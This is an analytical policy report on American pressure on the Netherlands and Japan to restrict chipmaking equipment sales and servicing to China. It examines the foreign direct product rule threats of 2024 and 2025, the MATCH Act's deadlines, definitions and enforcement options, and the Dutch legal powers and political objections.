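Washington turned its attention to the servicing of chipmaking equipment after Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro phone during the American commerce secretary's visit to China in 2023. The phone's advanced chip surprised American export control officials, according to the NZ Herald. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made the chip with DUV machines it already owned, so a ban on new sales could not have stopped its production.

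In March 2024 Estevez said the United States was asking allies not to service certain equipment in China, according to Asia Business Daily's *Maximizing Export Control Effects by Pressuring the Netherlands and Japan*. He argued for tighter controls to the Dutch government and then to the Japanese government in June, according to Freifeld's *US pushes Netherlands, Japan to further restrict chipmaking equipment to China* (2024). Neither government announced a ban on servicing.

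In mid-July, Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration was threatening to use the foreign direct product rule if the allies did not add their own restrictions. The dispute centred on ASML and Tokyo Electron's servicing of machines in advanced Chinese fabs (van Gerven, 2024, *Reuters: ASML exempt from upcoming US export rule update*). ASML released its quarterly results at about the same time, and its shares fell 11 per cent that day amid fears of tighter American policy, according to The Wire China.

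Estevez said that week that persuasion was slow because some allies thought the United States could "absorb more retaliation" from China than they could, and he conceded that they were probably right, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Allies Hesitant to Control Chips Because of Chinese Retaliation* (2024). He also said that the prospect of AI in China's military frightened them. A week later Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, told a hearing that using the rule would be "escalatory" but might get allies' attention and secure their cooperation, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported.

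Two weeks after the threat became public, Reuters reported that the United States planned to exempt Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. ASML's shares rose by as much as 10 per cent and Tokyo Electron's closed more than 7 per cent higher, according to NBC San Diego. Investors had evidently thought the United States might carry out the threat. Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese government had announced anything in return.

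The bargaining continued through the autumn. In September Fortune (2024) reported that China had threatened to retaliate against Japan if it tightened its controls further. BIS published its rule, with the exemptions, on 2 December. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), a consultancy's memo from the following day, describes the exemptions as part of an exchange in which the two governments were expected to announce related controls of their own within weeks.

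The Netherlands and Japan extended their own controls fairly quickly. In mid-January 2025 the Dutch government announced a licence requirement for certain measuring and inspection systems, which took effect in April. Japan proposed additions to its list at the end of January and brought them into force in May. The Dutch measure matched part of the American rule of December 2024, in which BIS had also widened its controls on inspection equipment. But neither government announced a general ban on servicing, which had been the main subject of the threat. ASML left its forecasts unchanged the day after BIS published the December rule, according to Fortune's *Dutch chip giant asml forecasts Trump tariffs won’t have a ‘material impact’* (2024).

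The allies may also have changed how they treated particular Chinese buyers. The House Select Committee on the CCP counted sales to companies that were on an American restricted list when the sale took place. In 2024 ASML sold these companies $2.98 billion worth of equipment and services and Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion, compared with $786 million for the three American equipment makers together. Partial figures for early 2025 suggest that ASML and Tokyo Electron's sales to such companies fell below the 2024 level but stayed above that of 2022. The fall could reflect quiet controls agreed in the 2024 bargaining, or it could reflect the timing of deliveries. The committee did not know whether it would last.

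### Kessler's warning

Jeffrey Kessler, who took over BIS in March 2025 under the Trump administration, wanted to spend much less time on talks with allies. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek ‘Massive’ Increase in China Penalties* (2025) is based on a recording of his meeting with staff that month. He said the United States had a technological lead of 18 to 36 months over China and that he would not spend 12 of those months in formal talks with Europe or Japan. He said BIS would decide which controls it wanted allies to adopt and then "go and get it", with a plan in case they refused. A month earlier, he had told senators that diplomacy was an important part of effective export controls.

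Four Democratic lawmakers objected. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, predicted that "bullying" allies while imposing tariffs on them would fail and make them less willing to cooperate on China, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Democratic Lawmakers Fear BIS Will Harm Export Controls by Cutting Consultations* (2025). He expected this to lead to unilateral controls that hurt American workers without constraining China.

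Kessler made his warning public at a House hearing on 12 June 2025. According to Nimitz Tech (2025), a newsletter that summarises hearings, he said it would be best for allies to adopt matching controls willingly, but where that was not possible, "we should consider the foreign direct product rule". Van Gerven reported that Kessler complained about backfilling but did not specify which allied controls fell short, and suggested that servicing was one possibility. Kessler named no deadline, and he told Meeks at the same hearing that BIS had no immediate plans for new semiconductor measures against China.

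BIS did not carry out the warning. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the agency as relatively inactive for most of the administration's first year and a half and mentions no extension of the rule to the allies it exempts. BIS even suspended its rule on affiliates of listed companies during trade negotiations with China.

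In November 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, urged Congress to support ending the exemption for all 33 countries, according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China’s chipmaking* (2025). The House Select Committee wanted Washington to use the rule if necessary, but also suggested offering allies lower tariffs or joint investment. Representative Young Kim was still asking Kessler about alignment with Japan and the Netherlands in July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Young Kim (2026).

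### Did the threat work?

One reading of this record is that the threat worked, so Washington never had to carry it out. If BIS had imposed licence requirements on ASML, The Hague would have had less to gain by cooperating and more reason to resist. Exemptions that Washington could later withdraw gave both governments a reason to adopt their own controls. The 2024 round fits this reading best, because both governments announced new controls within two months of receiving their exemptions.

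Allied governments may instead have learned from repeated exemptions that they could refuse. The best evidence is servicing. In March 2024 Washington asked the allies to stop it, in July it threatened them over it, and in December it exempted them without obtaining a public ban. Kessler raised the threat again in 2025 and did nothing when they still refused. A Dutch official could reasonably conclude from those two years that refusing had done the Netherlands very little harm.

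Dutch behaviour in 2026 partly supports both readings. In November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" over the MATCH Act (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Ma, citing Reuters, reported that his government plans to ask Washington not to enforce the bill if it becomes law. That plan makes sense only if Dutch ministers think another reprieve is possible.

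But the Dutch have also lobbied hard against the bill, which suggests they take it seriously. In June, Sjoerdsma signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains, the same week the Dutch were lobbying in Washington (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*).

It is unclear why the allies made no new concessions after Kessler's warning. They may have doubted him because of the earlier exemptions, or because the administration was seeking a trade agreement with Beijing and relaxing some of its own controls. They had less reason to doubt that BIS would enforce foreign direct product rules in general. In June 2026, BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million for supplying Huawei with German-made goods covered by a different foreign direct product rule.

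Neither reading explains the 2023 controls, which both governments adopted before Washington had made any public threat. Security concerns and private persuasion explain them better. Concern about Chinese military technology may also help to explain why the allies restricted the most advanced machines first and were slower to restrict older ones, but governments that gave up only what cost them least would have done the same.

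American pressure seems to have mattered even where allies shared the concern. The Dutch had their own reasons to restrict exports, but their controls of September 2023, September 2024 and April 2025 each followed an American measure covering similar equipment, which suggests that Washington largely set the agenda.

The threat to apply the foreign direct product rule probably added only a little to this. In the one round where Washington made the threat explicit and then struck a bargain, it gained controls on some inspection systems, further Japanese restrictions and perhaps some quiet limits on sales to particular fabs. It did not get the end to servicing that it had made the threat to secure.

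## How the MATCH Act turns the threat into a deadline

Until now, BIS has been free to threaten allied toolmakers, exempt them or leave them alone. The MATCH Act would give American officials a fixed number of days to persuade allied governments to adopt matching controls, meaning controls under an ally's own law with the same practical effect as the American ones. If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to equipment from that country.

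### From an April bill to the December defence bill

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 8170, on 2 April 2026 with five other Republicans and five Democrats. He offered a substantially different text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), for the House Foreign Affairs Committee's session of 22 April. The Senate has its own bill, S. 4281.

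In July, lawmakers moved to attach the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Sponsors often try to attach other measures to the defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three measures needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The measures had gained momentum as lawmakers examined Chinese access to Nvidia's AI chips, an issue that had little to do with ASML or Tokyo Electron.

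On 8 December the House and Senate released separate drafts of the defence bill with identical language on export controls, so S. 4281 no longer matters much as a separate bill. The House draft, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has more than 4,000 pages. On 9 December, *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026) reported that a vote was possible that week. Both chambers still had to pass the bill and President Trump had to sign it.

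### The timetable

The committee text sets out the procedure in the most detail. Its deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law:

- **Immediately:** The head of BIS and the secretary of state open talks with every "allied supplier country". That means any country that makes the key equipment and is not a "country of concern", such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
- **Within 90 days:** They review which equipment and which Chinese factories are important enough to control, and they repeat the review every year.
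- **Within 120 days:** They report to Congress on the talks, including which allies have not matched and what incentives might persuade them.
- **Within 240 days:** They certify that all allied supplier countries have matched, or give Congress a list of those that have not. The Commerce Department must also close any gaps in the controls on American-made equipment by then.

If officials cannot certify, the Commerce Department must apply countrywide controls to key equipment from the listed countries, require a licence for servicing at key Chinese factories, and prohibit companies in the listed countries from supplying those factories.

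The department can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, to day 300 at the latest. The State, Defense and Energy departments must agree, and an ally must be taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching. The bill as introduced set a deadline of 150 days and allowed an extension of up to 90, to day 240 at the latest.

Allies would have less time than these figures suggest, because the talks start before officials have decided what to control. Under the committee text, an ally might not see the list of machines until day 90, which would leave it 150 days, compared with 90 under the original bill.

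Certification is also difficult because a single government that had not matched would prevent it. The definition of key equipment includes components, so Germany, where Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's scanners, probably counts as an allied supplier country alongside the Netherlands and Japan. Without certification, the export controls would apply only to equipment from countries on the list, but the servicing clause has no such limit. Read literally, the clause would require a Japanese engineer to get an American licence even if Japan had matched and only the Netherlands had not.

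Officials could correct that, because the bill lets them lift the American controls for an ally that has matched them. Lifting the controls is optional (officials "may" do it), but they "shall" reimpose them within 60 days if they find that the ally has materially weakened its own. The committee text adds that an ally can weaken its controls through "licensing administration policies or practices". This closely fits the Dutch case, where the dispute is mainly about licensing decisions.

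The whole MATCH Act expires after five years. But the export control law that BIS already uses is permanent, so BIS could keep similar controls afterward if it wanted to.

### Which machines and which factories

Both April texts define the equipment in two ways. Officials must include any machine or component that no country of concern makes in high volume and to the standard of the market leader. This test would exempt equipment as Chinese suppliers caught up, although the original bill fixed the comparison at the date of enactment. Officials must also include everything on a minimum list, whatever their review finds.

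The original minimum list named all immersion DUV scanners, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", along with cryogenic etching machines and certain deposition tools. It also presumptively included everything in the American control list's main entries for chipmaking equipment, even the looser list BIS created for less sensitive machines. The committee text is narrower for most equipment, but its effect on scanners is much the same. It no longer names them, but it refers to the entry for less accurate immersion scanners and leaves out that entry's limits on overlay, so ASML's NXT:1980Di would still be subject to a countrywide control.

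This would reverse BIS's December 2024 decision not to impose a countrywide control on those scanners. The committee text would restrict sales to Chinese-owned fabs that make chips for cars as well as those that make chips for Huawei.

The definition of factories changed more. The original bill's definition covered any facility that "is or ever has been" controlled by, or manufacturing for, Huawei or several other Chinese companies, and it extended to their research partners. Because it did not require the facility to be in China, read literally it would have included Taiwanese fabs that made Huawei's chips before 2020, which the sponsors almost certainly did not intend.

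The committee text removes that language and no longer names Huawei or the chipmaker Hua Hong. It covers advanced-chip factories in countries of concern, and SMIC, CXMT and YMTC factories that were already under American end-user or end-use controls at the start of 2026. It also covers every Chinese company that makes chipmaking equipment. Those companies could no longer buy the foreign parts and tools they use to develop replacements for ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines.

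Existing foreign-owned factories in China are exempt if their owners and the owners' ultimate parent companies are headquartered outside the countries of concern. The exemption ends if the owner sells the factory to a Chinese company, and it does not cover new factories. It is unclear whether a new building at an existing site would qualify. In the committee text, the exemption from countrywide controls mentions exports but not servicing, which may be an oversight.

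Samsung and SK Hynix would benefit most, but they would still need annual American approval for equipment for their Chinese plants. This requirement has applied since the start of 2026, as 권 (2026) reports in the Korean article *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민*. By 9 December, they had not received approval for 2027. The article also cites a Reuters report that SK Hynix's American subsidiary Solidigm had dropped a $45 billion plan for two memory factories in New York. Solidigm had hoped to pay for them by expanding its plant in Dalian, but American permission for the equipment was slow to come.

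### Applicable items and servicing

Most of the bill's legal reach comes from one term, "applicable item". Both April texts define it as anything that "is or can be made subject to" the Export Administration Regulations, and they give three examples of foreign goods:

- direct products of American technology or software, or of plants that are themselves such products
- goods with more than zero per cent of controlled American content
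- goods that contain a chip "presumptively" designed or made, directly or indirectly, with American technology, software or equipment

BIS's current rules set the de minimis threshold to zero only for certain machines, and usually only if the machine contains an American chip. Under the MATCH Act's definition, one controlled American valve would be enough to bring a machine under American law. If a company replaced the valve and every other American part, the machine would probably still contain a chip, and the presumption about chips would bring it back under American law.

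That presumption is stronger than BIS's present red flag because Congress would be instructing officials to assume that the chip has an American connection. The presumption would make designing out almost useless for escaping American jurisdiction, though it would not help a prosecutor who had to prove in court that a particular chip came from an American tool.

In American export law, an "item" can also be software or technology, but BIS's two product rules for equipment cover neither. The MATCH Act would let BIS cover both. It defines servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, training, troubleshooting, software updates and passing on good maintenance practice, whether the engineer is in the factory or working remotely.

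Of the two April texts, the original bill required officials to refuse servicing licences. The committee text requires a licence for servicing but directly applies a presumption of denial only to exports. A later clause requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", which could mean the same standard as for exports or the same standard in every country. BIS could therefore allow safety repairs while refusing upgrades, for example, or approve so many applications that little would change.

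### How the versions differ

The defence bill's terms in this table come from press accounts, chiefly those by Stan and by Busan Ilbo, in *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026). A dash means those accounts do not cover the point.

| | H.R. 8170 as introduced, 2 April | Committee text, 22 April | Defence bill, 8 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of equipment and factories | 60 days | 90 days | – |
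| Deadline for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Extension | Once, up to 90 days | Once, up to 60 days | – |
| Policy on export licences | Denial | Presumption of denial | – |
| Servicing at key factories | Licence required, policy of denial | Licence required, standard unclear | Licence required |
| Equipment | All immersion DUV scanners; cryogenic etching and some deposition tools; presumptively the looser list | Immersion DUV scanners by reference to the control list; the stricter entries | Immersion DUV scanners; advanced hybrid and thermocompression bonding tools |
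| Existing foreign-owned factories in China | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Expiry | Five years | Five years | Five years |

The defence bill adds bonding tools, which join finished chips to one another. Manufacturers use them to stack memory for AI processors. The leading suppliers include Besi of the Netherlands and Hanmi of South Korea, so the bill would put pressure on Seoul as well as on The Hague and Tokyo.

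Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, called the defence bill's version softer than the original. But he said it would still require a ban on using American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The negotiators seem to have returned to the shorter deadline while keeping at least some of the weaker terms.

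### Methods other than the foreign direct product rule

When Kessler threatened the allies in 2025, he named the foreign direct product rule, but the committee text leaves the method open. It requires the Commerce Department to act "directly or indirectly" and lists several options, ending with "other methods". One option is to remove the exemption that Dutch and Japanese sellers now have, which would fully apply BIS's existing product rules to them.

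The department could restrict how foreign companies use American components. A light source made in California is subject to American export law wherever it goes, so BIS could let a toolmaker buy one only on condition that the finished scanner does not go to China. BIS would not have to trace the origin of any chip or claim that the scanner itself is American. The committee text lists light sources, optics, lasers, some power generators and the electrostatic chucks that hold wafers in place as components for officials to consider. The pressure on ASML or Tokyo Electron would depend on how quickly they could replace such parts.

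The other option is General Prohibition 10 of the Export Administration Regulations. It forbids anyone to sell, buy, finance, use or service an item subject to the regulations while knowing that a violation involving that item has occurred or is about to occur. The committee text pairs it with section 764.2, which lists offences such as helping someone else commit a violation. In May 2025, BIS used the prohibition to warn companies worldwide against using Huawei's Ascend chips, which it presumed Huawei had obtained in breach of American controls.

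BIS might argue that the prohibition covers servicing when a Chinese fab uses an ASML scanner to make chips for Huawei without the required American licence. On this argument, an engineer who knows this and repairs the scanner is helping with a violation, even if no American rule covers the repair itself. But BIS would have to show what the engineer or the company knew. The chips are also subject to American law only because of another foreign direct product rule, the one for Huawei, so using General Prohibition 10 would shift the dispute from the scanner to the chips but still depend on a product rule.

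The drafters seem to have doubted that the foreign direct product rule could do everything they wanted. The original bill already allowed limits on components, and less than three weeks later the committee text added General Prohibition 10 and the removal of exemptions. That text mentions General Prohibition 10 again in the clause on servicing, where the present product rules are weakest. But lawyers often list several methods to give an agency a choice, and a limit on American components may also be easier to defend to allies than a claim to control a whole Dutch machine. The list is better evidence that the drafters doubted the rule's reach over servicing than that they doubted it covers scanners.

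The committee text also requires BIS to write to the affected companies' chief executives when it imposes the controls. The letters would explain the new obligations and the penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison for criminal violations. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction, or €120 million for a €60 million scanner. A chief executive who received such a letter could not claim ignorance and might worry about being arrested while travelling. The drafters evidently want to influence companies directly, whatever their governments decide.

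### The arguments for and against the bill

Baumgartner argues that the MATCH Act would stop China from buying the world's best chipmaking machines, Shepardson and Freifeld reported. In the original bill, the sponsors argue that AI and other advanced computing are changing the balance of military power, that the United States and its allies still lead in the equipment needed to make the chips, and that adversaries are exploiting gaps between these countries' export controls.

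The sponsors also want to protect American toolmakers. Both April texts use the phrase "level global playing field", and the committee text forbids officials from using the extension in a way that harms American companies' technological lead over allied ones. This helps explain why members of both parties support the bill, but it also gives allies reason to suspect commercial motives. When the United States made its request in 2022, it had already accepted losses for its own companies. The MATCH Act would tighten some American controls too, but it mainly targets sales that allied companies still make.

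ASML has told members of the Dutch parliament that the restrictions could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation, Stan reported. The Dutch government mainly objects to the bill's reach beyond American borders, and Germany, France and other EU countries backed the Dutch position at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, 이 (2026) reports in *EU, 美 대중 반도체 장비 수출 통제 'MATCH 법안'에 공동 반발*. Not all supporters of tighter controls put coercion first. Chen and Tozzi (2026) argue in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that the United States must rally its partners to keep the equipment from China.

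One practical objection to a public deadline is that Chinese buyers, who stocked up in 2023, would know how long they have to do so again. The sponsors accept this, since both April texts require officials to weigh the risk of stockpiling before extending the deadline. At its 2026 capacity of about 130 machines a year, ASML could build roughly 53 immersion scanners in 150 days, 85 in 240 and 107 in 300. China would get only some of them, because ASML has many other customers this year. The shorter deadline in the defence bill would still limit stockpiling.

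### Would a deadline make the threat more credible?

BIS's earlier threats were weak partly because BIS could drop them without consequence. Under a legal duty to act, officials who did nothing would be ignoring an act of Congress, and they would have to give Congress a list of the allies that had refused. An allied minister could no longer assume that a friendly conversation with the Commerce Department would settle the matter.

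An ally that weighs only its own costs will match if the cost of matching is less than the cost of American controls multiplied by the chance that Washington imposes them. If matching costs 10 units and American controls would cost 12, the ally should match only if it puts that chance above 10/12, or about 83 per cent. After the reprieves of 2024 and 2025, few allied officials would have put it that high. A statutory deadline would raise their estimate, though perhaps not above that threshold.

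The calculation also depends on whether American controls would hurt an ally more than its own controls would. Its companies would lose many of the same sales either way. If Washington imposed the controls, the allied government could blame Washington, and Beijing might punish it less. In that case, even a threat that was certain to be carried out would fail, because the ally would prefer to be forced. But an ally that refused to impose its own controls would let American officials decide on its companies' licences. The Dutch government seems to care about that, since it took back the licensing of older immersion scanners in 2024. That episode is the best precedent for the MATCH Act, although it concerned one type of machine and a limited group of buyers.

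The bill also leaves officials a good deal of discretion. Instead of copying the American controls, allies can adopt "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect", a phrase the April texts do not define. A strict official might compare the number of machines delivered to Chinese fabs, while a lenient one might accept a confidential promise to refuse certain applications. Because the Dutch and Japanese governments publish little about their licensing decisions, outsiders would find it hard to challenge a generous certification. But a vague standard would also let an ally tighten its controls quietly and avoid provoking Beijing.

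The committee text contains a more surprising potential loophole in section 4, which provides that nothing in the act directs officials to enact "unilateral controls or licensing policies" where an ally's controls do not have the same practical effect. The provision is probably meant to keep American companies from facing restrictions that their competitors do not. But the duty to extend American controls arises in that same situation, when an ally has not matched them. An administration that wanted to avoid a confrontation could argue that section 4 makes the extension optional. A court might well reject that reading because it would defeat much of the act, but a court may never consider it.

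Both April texts apply the provision that exempts export controls from the usual form of judicial review. This would make it hard for ASML to challenge the controls, or for a company such as Lam Research to sue BIS for failing to issue them. If BIS missed the deadline, the remedies would be political, such as hearings, blocked nominations or a stricter law.

The 2024 TikTok law is a discouraging precedent for the MATCH Act. Congress voted by large majorities to ban the app unless ByteDance, its Chinese owner, sold the American business. Much like the MATCH Act, the law set a deadline of 270 days and allowed one extension of up to 90 days. The Supreme Court upheld it, but President Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it and renewed the order until a deal went through about a year after the deadline. The MATCH Act would be easier to delay, because Dutch and Japanese companies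 would face no new restrictions until the Commerce Department wrote the regulations. The TikTok ban took effect automatically, so companies that relied on the president's order risked liability later.

### The White House and Beijing

The administration's record does not suggest that it would enforce the deadline regardless of the consequences. BIS did not act on Kessler's 2025 warning, and it relaxed one of its rules as part of the trade agreement with China. Faisal reported that Washington still allows Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China case by case. Strict enforcement of the MATCH Act could put the trade agreement at risk, and Beijing could respond by reviving the rare-earth rule that it suspended in return for BIS's concession.

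The administration could see the bill as useful in negotiations. It could tell Dutch and Japanese officials that Congress had left it no choice, and it could offer to apply the law slowly or leniently to China in exchange for concessions. These two uses conflict, because allies would have little reason to match American controls if they thought the United States might trade them away.

Putting the MATCH Act in the defence bill makes it harder for Trump to block. He would have to veto the whole bill, as he did in December 2020, when Congress overrode him within ten days. But he could sign the bill and still declare that Congress cannot require him to negotiate. Presidents of both parties have signed defence bills while declaring that Congress cannot dictate their diplomacy. The Dutch government's plan to ask Washington not to enforce the act is therefore realistic. If Trump signed the bill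 on 31 December, the 150 days would end on 30 May 2027.

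## Whether the Netherlands and Japan can and will adopt matching controls

Under the MATCH Act, an ally can avoid American controls only by adopting matching ones, and analysts disagree about whether the Netherlands and Japan have the legal power to do so. In its spring 2026 commentary on the bill, CSIS states that neither government can control an item on its own unless the Wassenaar Arrangement also covers it. The arrangement is the main multilateral agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). If the commentary were right, the bill would require controls that Dutch and Japanese ministers could not legally adopt.

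### What the Wassenaar Arrangement allows

The Wassenaar Arrangement does not stop its members from controlling more than the items on its common lists. The 42 members agree on the lists, but each decides for itself which exports to permit. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan both began to require licences for chipmaking equipment that was not on the lists. The United States, also a member, has imposed its own controls on China since 2022 without leaving the arrangement.

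*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a 2025 study by other authors at CSIS, contradicts the think tank's commentary. It finds that American allies can generally control chips and chipmaking equipment outside the multilateral agreements, and that a lack of legal authority cannot fully explain why they have lagged behind the United States. The study also argues that Wassenaar prohibits controls on a single country, because its founding document says it will not be "directed against any state or group of states". But that clause concerns the common lists, and the United States has singled out China despite it.

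The Dutch and Japanese governments long preferred to control little beyond what the multilateral agreements covered. That became harder to sustain because the Wassenaar Arrangement adds items only by consensus, usually once a year, and one addition can take up to three years. Russia is a member and can block any addition, so one meant to slow Chinese chipmaking has almost no chance of being adopted.

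The 2025 study found that neither the Netherlands nor Japan has a public equivalent of the Entity List for chipmakers, a general control on servicing chip factories, or anything like the foreign direct product rule. The MATCH Act covers particular factories and servicing as well as machines, so an ally with ample power over scanner exports could still struggle to match the other controls.

### Dutch power over machines

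Dutch export controls build on the European Union's dual-use regulation of 2021. Its Annex I lists items that need a licence to leave the EU from any member state. National officials, not the European Commission, decide on each application. Article 9 lets a member state add items for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Dutch government cited that article when it issued its first controls on chipmaking equipment in June 2023.

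The Netherlands adopted its controls by ministerial regulation, which is one of the quickest ways to make law there. The trade minister signs the regulation and publishes it in the government gazette, then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, but does not need their approval. Parliament does not vote on it, and the Council of State, which advises on bills and government decrees, does not have to review it. MPs can question the minister or pass a motion asking for a change, but the regulation remains in force unless the minister withdraws it or a court sets it aside.

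A court would ask whether the control really protected public security. In two German cases in 1995, *Werner* and *Leifer*, the European Court of Justice held that public security includes a country's external security, and that a serious disturbance in its foreign relations can affect that security. A Dutch minister could therefore justify the control by citing the military uses of Chinese chips, and perhaps the harm that a break with the United States would do. Protecting American toolmakers from unfair competition, which is one of the MATCH Act's aims, would not be a sufficient justification.

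Since November 2025, immersion DUV scanners have been in Annex I. The Commission added them with several other items, which member states had committed to control though they had failed to win consensus at Wassenaar. The Dutch government therefore doesn't need a new law to stop sales of these scanners to China. Its officials already see every export licence application and could refuse them all. Dutch administrative law would require them to give reasons for each refusal, and a company could appeal, but courts usually give governments wide latitude on national security.

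These rules apply to every destination outside the EU, so they are not countrywide controls in the American sense. The difference matters little in practice, because the MATCH Act's April texts accept "licensing policies" with the same effect. A Dutch rule that never mentioned China could qualify if officials refused licenses for exports to China and approved them for Taiwan.

### Dutch power over factories, parts and repairs

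The EU's ordinary export controls do not include a list of forbidden buyers. According to CSIS's study, member states have to use sanctions to restrict specific organisations. Sanctions require all 27 governments to agree. The EU has used them against Chinese companies that it accused of supplying Russia's arms industry, but Hungary or any other member could block sanctions on SMIC or CXMT.

For goods that already need a licence, officials can get round this problem by considering the buyer. They can refuse a scanner to SMIC and approve the same model for a maker of car chips without publishing a list of refused or approved buyers. This may be what CSIS's commentary means by "discreet" Dutch steps against advanced fabs. For unlisted goods, the Dutch government can require an individual exporter to get a licence if it believes that the goods may serve a weapons programme or, in some cases,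 a military user. An ordinary commercial chip factory, even an advanced one, doesn't obviously meet that test.

The Dutch government's power over servicing depends on what ASML supplies. The EU regulation treats software and technology as items, so the government can control them as it controls machines. Sending a software update from Veldhoven to Shanghai is an export, and so is reading out controlled technical instructions over the telephone. The government can also add spare parts to its control list. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that the government would probably let some of ASML's licences for servicing and spare parts in China lapse at the end of that year. No public refusal followed, but the report indicates that some of this work already needed Dutch permission.

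The regulation has separate rules for an engineer's work in a Chinese fab, which it classes as "technical assistance". The term covers repairs, maintenance and training, but the regulation requires a licence only when the work is linked to weapons or military use. To control repairs at commercial fabs, the Netherlands would probably need an act of parliament or EU sanctions.

An engineer cannot keep a scanner running for long without replacement parts, new software or controlled documents. The Dutch government could therefore prevent much of the servicing in China by refusing licences for those items, without regulating the engineer. This would not stop ASML from using parts it already holds in Asia, because Dutch law does not control goods after they have left the EU. It also would not affect parts that ASML buys in Asia and ships directly to Chinese customers.

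### What The Hague objects to

The Dutch government could do most of what Washington wants, so its resistance is mainly a choice. *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026), a published set of questions and answers, shows that MPs began asking about the bill within days of its introduction. By June they were asking about a newspaper report that possible restrictions on ASML had come up even during the Dutch king's visit to the United States (Sjoerdsma, *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*, 2026). According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, the trade minister has opposed the bill's extraterritorial reach in letters to parliament, arguing that countries should be responsible for their own export controls.

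Sjoerd Sjoerdsma took that argument to Washington in late June, when he met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*). It was the second visit by Dutch cabinet members in a short time to discuss the bill, and Sjoerdsma left his meeting with Lutnick mainly irritated, according to *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026).

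Dutch objections sharpened in November, once the MATCH Act seemed likely to be added to the annual US defence bill. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson calling extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the government's main priority was to get the act out of the defence bill, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026). The next day, ten MPs submitted a motion asking the government to press the European Commission to publicly reject the extraterritorial provisions.

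At the EU trade ministers' meeting on 30 November, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden joined Germany and France in supporting the Dutch. Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who took part by video. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and offered closer coordination on an equal footing, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relayed Politico's reporting.

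Prime Minister Rob Jetten raised the matter in Paris in early December, alongside President Macron. The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, warning that the MATCH Act could undermine the technological advantage that Washington wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Two days later, the same outlet's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that Jetten would appeal to Congress directly. Stan reported that Sjoerdsma returned to Washington on 9 December for two days of meetings.

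Most of these statements, like those of the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, are about the bill's reach and the way Washington is pursuing it. None is an objection to the aim of keeping the most advanced chipmaking technology from China, which Dutch governments have supported since they blocked the first EUV sale.

The Dutch government also objects to what the bill would restrict. Jetten called it "unnecessary, given the existing rules and agreements already in place", ABC News reported. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all, according to Quell. The government could resolve its objection over jurisdiction by imposing the same restrictions under Dutch law, but it has not offered to. Sjoerdsma's warning about ASML is probably exaggerated, since the bill exempts existing foreign-owned factories and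 ASML also sells many dry scanners in China.

Šefčovič defended the present rules as effective and said "there is no leakage". That may well be true of smuggling, but the sponsors of the MATCH Act object mainly to sales and servicing that European governments permit.

The commercial cost to the Netherlands of agreeing to matching controls has fallen. The investment research firm Morningstar, cited by ABC News, estimates that the bill could threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales in China, or about 11 to 16 per cent of the company's forecast sales for 2026. Morningstar also thought ASML could redirect most of those sales to other customers. Compromise would be easier for the Dutch government now, when ASML has more orders than it can fill, than in 2024, when China accounted for more than a third of the company's sales.

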